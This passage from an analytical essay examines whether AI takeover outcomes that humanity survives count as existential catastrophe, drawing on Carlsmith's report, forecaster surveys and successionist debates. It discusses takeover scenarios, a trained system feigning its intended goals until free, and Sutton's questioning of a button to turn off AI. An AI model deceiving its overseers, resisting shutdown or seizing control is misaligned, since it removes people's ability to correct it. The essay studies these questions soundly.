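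Another of Carlsmith's reasons concerns how the disempowerment comes about. He thinks that sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be the right path, and that some of them may have just claims to political rights. But he doesn't want AI systems to force that path on people before they understand what is at stake. This is a version of the argument for keeping options open while people reflect, and it has the same limit, since how much people lose still depends on how good a future they get.

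The meaning of a 95% probability is also unclear here. It reflects uncertainty both about what the systems would do and about how bad a given future would be. In a footnote, Carlsmith suggests tying judgements of this kind to a standard, such as what he would believe after six months of thought. That works well if six months of thought would lead to one answer, but if it could lead to either of two, as it did for Nadia, the probability partly measures his chance of hearing certain arguments first.

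### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Carlsmith worked, asked a number of people to review the report, and most of them gave a probability for each premise. For the sixth, Daniel Kokotajlo, Neel Nanda and David Thorstad gave 98%, Eli Lifland 95%, Ben Levinstein 90%, Christian Tarsney 80%, Ben Garfinkel 75%, an anonymous software engineer 70% and Leopold Aschenbrenner 50%. The median of these nine is 90%. (Another anonymous reviewer gave far less than 0.1%, but may have misread the question.)

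Aschenbrenner and Tarsney had different reasons for doubt. Aschenbrenner thought that systems nobody had managed to correct would probably have values that were only subtly wrong, and might even have better values than humans. Tarsney thought that in some of these scenarios people should have given the systems power voluntarily but hadn't. Neither made the incoherence objection, because neither claimed that the question had no answer.

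Someone can accept the sixth premise without being worried about AI. Thorstad gave it a probability of 98%, but thought the earlier premises so unlikely that his overall estimate was 0.00002%. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad lists several ways to reject the premise. One might think that creating additional people doesn't make the world better, that our descendants might suffer, or that posthuman successors might be wiser and more numerous than we are. He presents all of these as reasons to think that "a future without humanity" would not be catastrophic. But the premise also covers futures where people are still alive, and rejecting it for those futures would require other reasons.

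Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, disagreed much more. In September 2022, 20 of them, working separately, gave usable estimates for the sixth premise, ranging from 0.1% to 100% with a median of 76.5%. The median was 20% among the ten who were also AI experts and 96.5% among the other ten. They then discussed the questions as a team, joined by other superforecasters, and by May 2023 the median had fallen to 40%.

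In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith replied that the sixth premise is largely a matter of philosophy and ethics, which made him less inclined to defer to the superforecasters on it. That seems fair, because superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers eventually became known, and no later event will settle whether disempowerment was an existential catastrophe. The spread of their answers is also hard to interpret. Some forecasters may have had different values or imagined different futures, and a few may have forgotten to assume that the earlier premises were true.

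The sixth premise explains only a small part of the disagreement about the total. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives about 0.2%, roughly a twenty-fifth of Carlsmith's 5%. If they had accepted his 95% for the sixth premise, their total would have risen to only 0.5%. The remaining tenfold gap comes from the factual premises, especially the fifth, to which they gave 5% and he gave 40%.

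### Splitting the sixth premise

The probabilities Carlsmith assigned to his first five premises in 2021 multiply to 5.4%, his estimate of the chance that AI systems permanently disempower nearly everyone by 2070. This includes futures where the systems have killed everyone and futures where people live on without power. Carlsmith mentions extinction as one way to disempower people, but says a system could also gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. He doesn't estimate how likely each is.

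Suppose, for illustration, that half of the disempowerment outcomes are extinction, though nothing in the report supports this figure. Then 2.7 percentage points of the risk come from extinction, and only the other 2.7 depend on a judgement about survivable futures. The table shows the results for other assumptions. Its last column shows what share of the survivable futures would have to be catastrophes to get Carlsmith's 95%, if extinction always counts as one.

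| Assumed share of extinction | Risk from extinction | Risk that depends on judging survivable futures | Survivable futures that must be catastrophes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.5 points | 4.9 points | 94% |
| 25% | 1.4 points | 4.1 points | 93% |
| 50% | 2.7 points | 2.7 points | 90% |
| 75% | 4.1 points | 1.4 points | 80% |
| 90% | 4.9 points | 0.5 points | 50% |

How much the incoherence objection matters therefore depends on how much of the risk comes from extinction, which is a factual question. If extinction accounts for 90% of it, someone who refuses to call any survivable future a catastrophe still estimates a risk of 4.9%, close to Carlsmith's total. If it accounts for 10%, the same refusal cuts the estimate to about a tenth of that total.

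Anyone who gives the sixth premise a probability as low as 40%, the superforecasters' median, must think either that at most 40% of disempowerment outcomes involve extinction or that some cases of AI systems killing everyone would not be existential catastrophes.

The objection also doesn't apply to all of the third column. Suppose that in half of the survivable futures the systems keep people poor and oppressed. With a 50% share of extinction, another 1.35 points would then count as existential catastrophe by almost anyone's standards. People with different standards would disagree about the remaining 1.35 points, a quarter of the total. The extinction column doesn't depend on judgements about *survivable* futures, but it does depend on a judgement about how bad extinction is, and people disagree about that too.

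### Three meanings of "human values"

Carlsmith's premises never mention "human values". Many less formal arguments do, and Barnett has challenged one that he thinks lies behind a lot of people's intuitions about AI risk. In a post on the EA Forum, he set it out roughly as follows:

1. There is something called "human values".
2. Humans broadly share it.
3. It would be catastrophic if AIs lacked it.
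4. It is an extremely narrow target, so aligning AIs with it will take exceptional effort.

Barnett argues that "human values" can mean at least three things, and that each of them makes one of these premises false.

If "human values" means the aims people pursue in their own lives, such as wealth, status and happiness for themselves and their families, the second premise fails. Each of the eight billion people alive has a different set of aims. Nearly everyone who was alive a hundred years ago has died, so human values in this sense have been almost entirely replaced, and the premise would imply that the passage of time alone is a catastrophe.

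If "human values" means the rules that let people live together, such as laws against murder and theft, then people share them, but the fourth premise fails because these rules are not a narrow target. Barnett thinks very different civilizations, perhaps even alien ones, could arrive at the idea that stealing is wrong.

If it means culture, such as languages, tastes and styles, the third premise fails, because it isn't clear why changes in culture would be literally catastrophic. They might be if they wrecked people's laws and institutions, but then the argument relies on the second meaning again.

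Replies in the thread concentrated on the rules. One commenter said that an AI would be neither forced nor inclined to follow them, and that people have justified nearly every atrocity by deciding that the victims weren't really persons. The commenter added that AI systems might have a good rule against murder that applied only to each other, just as the human rule has never protected animals. Barnett answered that the fourth premise is about how hard the target is to hit, and that the commenter had partly conceded the point. He also expected AI systems to inherit human legal concepts, because people train them on human writing and build them to do human jobs. He added that many people naturally care even about animals, whereas nobody cares about maximizing the number of paperclips.

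Barnett is right that the fourth premise, as he worded it, is doubtful for basic rules, but the commenter's worry doesn't depend on that premise. A rule can be easy to discover and still not protect the people who discovered it first. Barnett also says explicitly that he isn't claiming AI systems will follow human norms automatically.

Someone could also repair the argument under the first meaning. An AI system could frustrate nearly all of people's aims even if those aims differ. A violinist and a property developer want very different things, but both need to be alive and fed to get them. A system that gave no weight to anyone's aims could therefore be a disaster for almost everybody, even though no single thing called "human values" exists. This repair works well for extinction and misery, but much less well for a future in which people can still play the violin and build houses and no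 longer have any say in civilization's direction.

The second meaning also doesn't settle whether that future would be a catastrophe. AI systems could come to own and run nearly everything without ever murdering or stealing. People who think this would be a catastrophe must be appealing to something besides the rules, probably a view about what kind of future is worth having. That is a fourth meaning, and it is the one that definitions of existential catastrophe need. The incoherence objection also applies most directly to this meaning, because people agree much less about which futures are worth having than about theft.

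### How close is close enough

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that disagreement between people is a reason to be less worried. She is responding to the claim that if superhuman AI systems achieved their goals, the result would probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. She replies that different people would probably still have somewhat different values after any amount of reflection, and even one person could reach different values depending on how the reflection went. Human values are therefore more like a region than a point. If an AI system's values fell inside that region, letting it decide the future would be no worse in expectation than letting some other human decide.

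Suppose a woman scores the future that her own values would produce at 100, and the future that a typical person's values would produce at 10. She is one person among billions, so her present prospects are worth about 10. If an AI system with typical human values takes over, the future is still worth about 10, and she has lost almost nothing in expectation. Compared with the best future open to humanity, the same takeover might lose 90% of the value. Grace's argument therefore fits the expected-value reading of existential catastrophe much better than the best-future reading.

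Grace acknowledges an exception for people who expected to control part of the future. If the woman belongs to a group that shares her values and expected to control 5% of the future, the future's prospects were worth 14.5 (5% of 100 plus 95% of 10). A fall to 10 is a loss of 31%, which is serious but well short of Greaves's thresholds if extinction is worth 0. Grace adds that anyone in this position should worry about more general problems than AI, since other people's values would be nearly as bad for them.

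The region of acceptable values may be larger still. Some people with terrible values rarely do anything very objectionable, because laws and other incentives discourage it. Grace expects these incentives to work less well on more capable systems. Even so, an argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems' values will fall outside the acceptable region, not just that perfect alignment is impossible. Nobody knows how large that region is.

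Grace is fairly optimistic about how closely AI systems' values would match human ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI risk, had argued that value is fragile: if you leave out one part, such as our dislike of boredom, you might get a future that repeats the same perfect moment forever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks very wrong, yet systems that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. Leaving out boredom is a mistake people make when they try to write down human values from memory. She has trouble thinking of a small difference in values that training might produce and that would be an absolute disaster.

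It is harder, though, to inspect a system's goals than to see whether a face in a photograph has a nose. Grace herself points out that training might accidentally produce a system that only pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to pursue others, which could be almost anything. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he described as far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and gave good moral reasons. This is evidence that language models understand what people care about, but a system that was only pretending would have answered the same way.

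Grace's argument is also about how good the future would be if the systems got what they wanted, so it has less force for people who value governing themselves. If a system with admirable values took control against everyone's wishes and ran the world well, someone who judges the future by whether humans govern themselves would still think it had lost most of its value.

### What claims and surveys ask about

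Public statements about AI risk don't always concern the same outcome. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that hundreds of prominent people signed it. Extinction is the only AI outcome the statement mentions, and it gives no probability, so people could sign it without having a view about futures in which humanity survives.

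In September 2026 the head of alignment science at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, made a similar claim. He wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and that he thought the chance was above 10% within the next decade, according to *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026). Two days after the news broke, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted the AI researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The headline presents Christiano's words as support for a warning about extinction, but they would also cover a future in which everyone survived.

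The same thing happens with "p(doom)", the popular name for a person's estimate of the risk from AI. Shendruk defines it as the probability of extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's estimates, which range from under 0.01% to 99.9%, and warns that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. If those people had different outcomes in mind, some of the gap between their estimates may not reflect disagreement.

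Surveys of AI researchers usually combine extinction and disempowerment in one question. In the best-known survey, conducted in 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

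Respondents have to make a value judgement to interpret the word "similarly". A researcher might think there is a 2% chance of extinction, a 2% chance that AI systems keep people in permanent poverty and oppression, and a 6% chance that people end up prosperous but powerless. She would answer 10% if she thinks the last outcome is as severe as extinction, and 4% if she doesn't. The survey can't separate such differences in values from differences in what people expect to happen.

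Another question in the same survey was more openly evaluative. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task, the outcome would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Extinction was only an example, so each respondent had to decide what else was bad enough to count.

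Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey went furthest in this direction. He asked people working on AI risk how likely the future was to be worth drastically less than it could have been, which is close to the definition of existential catastrophe, and received 44 responses. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* was surprised to find the estimates about fourth highest out of roughly 15 that others had published. The wording may partly explain this, since a question about lost value covers extinction (for anyone who thinks extinction would be a great loss) and many other futures. But people who choose to work on AI risk are also probably more worried about it than most.

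An October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), asked about destruction and loss of control separately. 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. At least a tenth of respondents therefore considered loss of control likely without considering destruction likely.

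The newer surveys haven't separated the outcomes any better:

| Who answered | What they were asked about | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 59 attendees of an event, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event, published March 2026 | A version of the 2023 question | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
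| Language models, published November 2026 | The 2023 question, word for word | 10% |

The two groups of attendees chose to come to their events, so their answers don't show that opinion has moved since 2023. The second row also leaves out "similarly" and "severe", which makes it easier to count a loss of control that leaves people comfortable. The last row comes from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Language models learn from what people write, so their answer is hardly independent evidence. The title also says "existential risk", although the question was about extinction or severe disempowerment.

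Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports the newest survey of researchers, in which more than half of respondents wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. People can agree on that without agreeing on which outcome they are trying to prevent.

Forecasters can also avoid the ambiguity by counting deaths, which doesn't require a theory of value. Ezra Karger, who worked on a forecasting tournament about existential risks, told 80,000 Hours that the organizers asked about extinction and catastrophe separately, defining a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2100, and the median domain expert gave it 12%. But neither question covers a future in which AI systems take control without killing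 anyone, so this method avoids the ambiguity by leaving out the disputed cases.

### Keeping the outcomes apart

Sienicki and Sienicki, in their October 2026 paper, keep those cases in but give them a category of their own. They distinguish three endpoints:

- Human extinction, when no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain.
- Irreversible collapse, when people permanently lose the capacity to maintain or rebuild a viable civilization.
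- Permanent disempowerment, when people permanently lose meaningful influence over where civilization is heading, along with any realistic way to regain it.

The endpoints can overlap, so adding up their probabilities would count some futures twice. Nor can forecasters multiply the chances of avoiding each endpoint, because whatever prevents one may also prevent another. The paper instead divides the total according to whether a sudden disaster comes first:

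P(existential outcome) = P(outcome with a disaster) + P(outcome without one)

A gradual and comfortable loss of control belongs in the second term. The paper points out that nobody can drop that term without explicitly assuming its probability is zero. Someone who estimates the risk from AI by imagining only engineered viruses and wars makes that assumption, perhaps without noticing.

How quickly something happens doesn't determine how much value judgement it takes to call it a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how many smaller harms from AI, such as disinformation, surveillance and economic disruption, could weaken institutions until a modest shock brought them down. This process is slow, but it ends in an unrecoverable collapse that most people would recognize and few would defend. A takeover could happen in a week and leave people rich, and calling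 that a catastrophe would take more value judgement.

Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities for the endpoints and don't claim that separating them removes the value judgement. They suggest describing human agency with a number between 0 and 1, but say that the scale isn't calibrated and doesn't specify how influence is divided among people or which decisions they can still contest. A world where a hundred people control the AI systems might score the same as one where everyone has a small vote. Even their claim that extinction is existential rests on the assumption that no successors would carry on what matters about humanity's future. Forecasters could still publish a probability for each endpoint, and readers could then decide which kinds of disempowerment to include in the total.

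## AI outcomes that humanity survives, case by case

To decide which kinds of disempowerment to include, readers need to know what value judgement each one involves and who would reject it. The choice can matter a lot. In an illustration from Forethought, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the futures in which it survives are a tenth as good as the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would gain 2% of the best feasible value (20 percentage points times a tenth), while making the surviving futures as good as possible would gain 72%.

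### A miserable tyranny

Suppose a regime uses AI to watch everyone and put down every revolt, keeps power until humanity dies out, and makes most of its subjects miserable. To call this a catastrophe, people must judge a world full of misery to be far worse than the free and fairly happy one they could otherwise have expected. Almost any moral view supports that judgement, because the regime makes people suffer, violates their rights and gives them no vote. It would also frustrate many strong preferences, as Bostrom says of existential catastrophes in general.

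People probably agree more about this outcome than about extinction. Knutsson thinks an empty world is the best possible one and Benatar would welcome a peaceful end to humanity, but neither has any reason to welcome endless misery. Greaves expects that people who don't consider premature extinction very bad would still count a takeover like this as an existential catastrophe. So a claim about a future that people survive can require a less controversial value judgement than a claim about extinction.

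The rulers would dissent, and so might believers in a cause that they think justifies any amount of suffering. Someone who judges by total welfare could dissent if the subjects' lives were grim but still barely worth living. Suppose humanity could otherwise expect 10^13 lives worth 50 units of welfare each, but the regime settles other stars and creates 10^16 lives worth 1 unit each. Total welfare is 20 times higher under the regime. But if the subjects are so miserable that their lives are worth less than nothing, adding more of them lowers the total.

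### Humans kept like pandas

*Beyond Existential Risk* counts it as an existential catastrophe if a misaligned superintelligent AI takes control and creates a future of almost no value but conserves *Homo sapiens*, "as we have done with giant pandas".

The conserved humans might live very well. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post, points out that farm animals suffer as a side effect of how people profit from them. A superintelligent AI would have no use for humans, so it would gain nothing by treating them badly. It would only need to care about them slightly, perhaps as much as people would care about a civilization of intelligent octopuses that could be protected with almost no resources. Humans could have excellent lives on a tiny fraction of the roughly 4 billion galaxies that a civilization from Earth could reach.

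Whether humans have lost most of their potential depends on how value grows with resources. If value grows in proportion to resources and humans keep one galaxy, they have lost all but a four-billionth of it, unless the AI does something worthwhile with the other galaxies. People with easygoing values, who would call a rich and free society of a hundred billion people mostly great, would think much less had been lost.

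People who care only about those already alive may still have reason to regret an unsettled galaxy. Bostrom argues that minds running on computers could live for as long as their physical resources lasted. If people alive today could become such minds, a smaller share of the universe would mean shorter lives for them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* makes a similar point and adds that a smaller share would also limit how far each person could develop. On this view, the humans in the sanctuary may have lost trillions of years of life. Someone who thinks that uploading kills the person would not accept this argument.

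Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that an AI would keep any humans around. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, on the book's website, they note that the number of horses fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. The remaining horses were still useful or had owners who loved them. A similar fall in the human population today would leave about 1.6 billion people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect worse, because an AI could find more efficient uses for the matter and energy that keep humans alive, and they think AI systems built in a race are unlikely to care about people even slightly.

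One commenter on the forum post thought the outcome very fragile, because AI systems that valued humans a little less would let them die out and systems that valued them a little more would share power. In a grimmer version from the same discussion, a stingy AI lets everybody die and later recreates humanity from genetic data and internet archives. Humanity would survive, and people could disagree about how good its new life was, but nearly everyone would condemn letting today's population die.

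### Comfort without control

In the prosperous but disempowered future, people no longer have a say in where civilization is going. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment* and contrast it with *absolute disempowerment*, in which AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Someone can lose control at one level and keep it at another. In the comfortable future, the violinist can still decide to learn a concerto and then learn it, but she can't join with others to decide what most of the economy is for. Chin and colleagues also summarize three kinds of disempowerment that Adam Bales distinguishes:

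- Domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people.
- Incapacitation, in which they undermine people's power to get desirable things.
- Disenfranchisement, in which they play the key role in determining humanity's future.

In the comfortable future, humanity could be disenfranchised without being dominated or incapacitated. People who judge a future by how well its inhabitants live have obvious reasons to object to domination and incapacitation, but not to disenfranchisement that leaves everyone well off. Calling such a future a catastrophe requires judging that collective self-government is worth more than nearly everything else a good future could contain, which is a much stronger claim than that self-government is valuable.

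According to Chin and colleagues, Sven Nyholm argues that self-control is usually good but control over others, as in slavery, is not. If the AI systems are beings whose interests count, humanity loses some power over others when it loses command of the economy, and it may have had no right to keep that power. It also loses power over its own affairs, and that loss is harder to justify. These two kinds of power are hard to separate in a single economy, because whoever allocates the resources decides for both humans and AI systems.

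Barnett denies that a loss of power must be a disaster. Someone who agrees might add that no ordinary person has ever noticeably influenced the direction of civilization, so each person would lose very little. Defenders of self-government can answer that people have influenced it collectively. Kulveit and colleagues mention voting, strikes and boycotts, and think that people's everyday work and spending steer the economy even more. They also doubt that people would stay comfortable without control, because a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

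If that forecast is right, the comfortable future turns into absolute disempowerment, which few people would defend. If the comfort lasts, the main remaining objection is that people should govern themselves even if someone else would do it better.

### Rich machines that feel nothing

The wealthy machine civilization without consciousness that Bostrom describes would be a catastrophe if things have value only if someone experiences them. The blogger Scott Alexander comes close to this view in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), where he writes that consciousness disappearing from the universe forever feels like a loss, "maybe a total loss".

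In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another page on the book's website, Soares uses a parable to argue that complexity alone would not make a civilization valuable. An AI burns everyone on Earth for fuel, takes apart the stars and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows. The shows are very complex, since no two puppets' speeches are alike, but they have no audience. The AI never had feelings and has long since had itself dismantled.

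Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is necessary for moral status. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) describes Danaher's "ethical behaviourism", on which anything that performs equivalently to beings with moral status has that status too. It also cites Floridi and Sanders, who argue that artificial agents can be moral patients (beings whose treatment matters morally) without having mental states in the traditional sense. Someone who accepted Danaher's view would grant moral status to machines that behaved like people who love, grieve and make plans, whether or not the machines were conscious, but probably not to the puppets.

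Greaves points out that a takeover by AI that can't feel need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI goes on to create many beings with good lives.

Whether machines would be conscious may be a harder question than whether a civilization without consciousness would be a catastrophe. Alexander hopes that consciousness is a basic feature of information processing, so that anything smart enough to replace humans would be at least as conscious as they are. But if only a few unusual kinds of processing produce consciousness, machines could outcompete humans without feeling anything. An observer might see the same cities and read the same poems in either case. People who agree that Bostrom's civilization would be a catastrophe might therefore be unable to tell it from a flourishing society of conscious machines.

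### Conscious machine successors

In another case, the machines are conscious and happy, they do science and make art, and few or no humans are left. People who would welcome this outcome call themselves, or are called, AI successionists. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium they held in New York in September 2025, with people from several leading AI companies in the audience.

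The organizer, Dan Faggella, argued for a "worthy successor". He compared consciousness to a flame that may be rarer and more valuable than anything else in existence, and humanity to the torch now carrying it. He thinks AI might carry the flame much further and create forms of bliss and moral value that humans can't imagine, and that if so, people shouldn't tie their moral hopes to "23 chromosomes" forever.

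The argument has some support from people who aren't successionists. Greaves thinks replacement by other intelligent, sentient beings need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. If intelligence and sentience are the only reasons humans matter, it is hard to explain why a galaxy of happier and wiser machines would be worse than a galaxy of people.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, compares AI systems to children. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing, and sees nothing "sacred about human DNA". In Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalls that Google co-founder Larry Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution.

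Successionists can consistently treat humanity as expendable and assume that conscious beings have an important place in the universe, although Futurism objects to this combination. They can think that consciousness matters enormously no matter who has it.

A better objection is that the machines might have to kill people to take over. Sutton has asked whether even that would be "so bad". Alexander imagines scientists detecting an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans, and presumably conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. Alexander bets that even Page would fight them, and thinks this is because people have rights to life, liberty and property that do not depend on being the superior species. Aliens who would violate those rights are also less superior than they believe.

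This is a strong argument against violent replacement, but it doesn't show that the resulting civilization would be worse than a human one, and it doesn't apply if nobody uses force. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept replacement in that case, and tells an optimistic story in which AI systems and cyborgs settle the galaxy while humans stay on Earth or gradually die out. He would want the successors to be conscious, to be distinct individuals rather than one hive mind, and to care about things like art and philosophy. He isn't sure they would care about such things, since music, for example, may be an accident of how human brains work.

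Some people at the symposium hoped to avoid the choice by merging humans with AI. Alexander doubts this would last. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs alone, but human players no longer add anything.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the successionists by accepting much of what successionists value. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say they care about the welfare of minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and want things no human wants. They hope humanity will build superintelligence someday, and think a future locked into 21st-century human values would be dystopian. They also think killing everybody would be a tragedy in its own right.

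Their main disagreement is about what would happen. They argue that superintelligent AI built in the present rush might not be conscious, and that even if it were, it probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing conscious minds. They think most possible minds don't value a variety of other minds. Such a mind could use its lead to take all the resources within reach and prevent any other civilization from arising there. They call this a "cosmic paradox of tolerance", because people who want a diverse and surprising universe can't hand it to a mind that would make it uniform. So they would back off from the rush and learn how to create good successors deliberately.

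If they are right, Faggella should oppose the current race by his own values. They would have little left to object to if they were wrong about the machines and the transition were voluntary. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, describes the dispute over whether AI is humanity's protector or successor as a clash of both forecasts and value judgments.

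Some objections would remain even with the best forecast. Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, argues that nothing is valuable from a cosmic vantage point. Value is always value *to someone*, and "we're valuable to us". On this view, people can reasonably want humanity to continue without claiming that humans are the best possible beings, but the successors' lives would also be valuable to the successors. Samuel and Faggella could therefore agree on every fact about the machines and still disagree about whether humanity's replacement was a catastrophe. Samuel also doesn't want to keep humanity exactly as it is. She thinks humans have always been changing and that humanism needs a better account of which changes to embrace.

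### One group's ideal for everyone

AI could also give a group of humans the power to build the future they consider best. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values*, which Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart wrote in 2024, explains why this might be a catastrophe even if the group means well:

1. People who broadly agree about good outcomes in today's world may, if they had much more power, want outcomes that the others would consider catastrophic.
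2. AI may help some people or groups to bring about futures closer to what they want.
3. The result may therefore be catastrophic by the values of most other people.

A utilitarian and a Christian might work together to reduce poverty. But with enough power, the utilitarian might replace people with efficient systems that produce pleasure and know nothing of the real world, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might consider the other's future a radical loss.

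Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) explains the first step, starting with surveys of happiness. The happiest countries are Scandinavian if researchers ask people to rate their lives from worst to best possible, Latin American if they ask about positive emotions, and African if they ask about meaning. Yet everyone agrees that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in constant pain. People learn what "happy" means from clear cases like these, which fit several definitions. Two people could agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness without noticing that they meant slightly different things by the word.

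Alexander thinks morality works the same way. Moral systems agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good, because people judge the systems by how well they fit such cases. The systems diverge when someone follows them to extremes. He compares them to train lines around San Francisco that share a track for several stops and then run to cities on opposite sides of the map.

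The divergence also happens within one person. Alexander describes his own morality as an attempt to follow all the lines at once, which works only while they share a track. Once they split, every destination seems awful to him because it is so far from the others. Human values might therefore be coherent enough for ordinary life but incoherent about the extreme futures that powerful AI could make possible. He adds that this is a problem only for people who, like him, think morality has to do with their own conception of it, since people who believe in moral facts can follow those instead.

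In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith applies the same idea to Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile, meaning that an AI with slightly wrong values would create a worthless future if it pursued them hard enough. Two ways of scoring outcomes may agree about ordinary options, but the physically possible outcome that scores highest on one may score no better than a random outcome on the other.

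Carlsmith asks why the same argument wouldn't apply between humans. Some of his friends think it would be fine to repeat one perfect experience forever, which Yudkowsky regards as the loss of nearly everything valuable. By the argument's logic, these friends are as dangerous to Yudkowsky as an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips. Utilitarians might split into factions with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure. Taken far enough, the argument implies that you can't even trust your future self, because your values might change slightly after you read a book.

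Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks that a great many people would create a future much better than one full of paperclips. But someone who rejects the conclusion about humans has to either weaken the argument about AI or identify something that humans share and AI systems would lack.

Disagreement between groups can increase the risk that each of them sees. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI causes extinction and a 30% chance that it lets one of three groups, all equally likely to win, impose its ideal on everyone. If each group regards both rivals' ideals as catastrophes, each puts the total risk at 25%. With ten such groups, the figure rises to 32%. If everyone shared the same ideal, it would be 5%. Under the every-standard rule, the agreed risk is also 5%, however many groups there are, because each ideal is a success by the winner's own standard.

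Before they know who will win, the ten groups might still agree that a takeover would be an existential catastrophe. Suppose each group scores its own ideal at 100, extinction and every rival's ideal at 0, and present prospects at 80. If each group is equally likely to win, a takeover is worth 10 to each of them, a loss of 87.5%. With Greaves's threshold at 50%, the takeover is an existential catastrophe by every group's standard. The agreement ends if one group becomes confident that it will win.

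A commenter on Carlsmith's essay, in a thread under *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, doubted that powerful beings with different values are a threat in general. The commenter argued that if they were, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, but it seems to have made people richer. Another commenter replied that people in the ordinary world care about each other and share many concerns (almost nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere), while Carlsmith was discussing what might happen if one person became dictator of the universe. Population growth is therefore good evidence that people with different values can live together when none of them has total control, but it is little evidence of what would happen if one of them did.

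### Ways to narrow the gap

AI Impacts lists only one counterargument, which is that all humans might substantially agree after extensive reflection. Carlsmith calls robust convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis", and Nadia's opposite conclusions about the galaxy of modest lives suggest one way it could fail. Partial convergence would still lower the risk each group saw, from 32% back to 25% if reflection reduced the ten groups to three.

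Compromise can help even if nobody changes their mind. Grace, whom AI Impacts quotes, imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes could satisfy both, although they might still fight over the energy needed to make them.

For harder cases, a commenter on *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* suggested a cautious rule, which is to match the scales of different moral views so that they roughly agree about ordinary situations, then choose the future whose lowest score is highest. Suppose the utilitarian's paradise scores 1,000 for the utilitarian and −500 for the Christian, the Christian's paradise scores the reverse, and an improved version of today's world scores 60 for both. The rule selects the improved world, which neither of them hates. But someone with realistic hopes of 1,000 might regard a permanent 60 as a catastrophe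 too.

The utilitarian and the Christian could also divide the galaxies equally. If the utilitarian values galaxies in proportion to their number and considers the Christian's half merely wasted, the result is worth half of her ideal. If she considers the Christian's half as bad as her own half is good, the result is worth nothing to her.

Carlsmith thinks the problem is partly one of power. People have never shared exactly the same values, and they live together partly because checks and balances keep them from finding out what others would do with total control. But he warns that a balance of power isn't enough, because a universe divided between AI systems that want staples and AI systems that want thumbtacks may contain nothing good, even though it has no dictator.

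The table sorts the six futures, assuming that each turns out as described and is permanent.

| Future | Judgement that makes it a catastrophe | Who would reject the judgement | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
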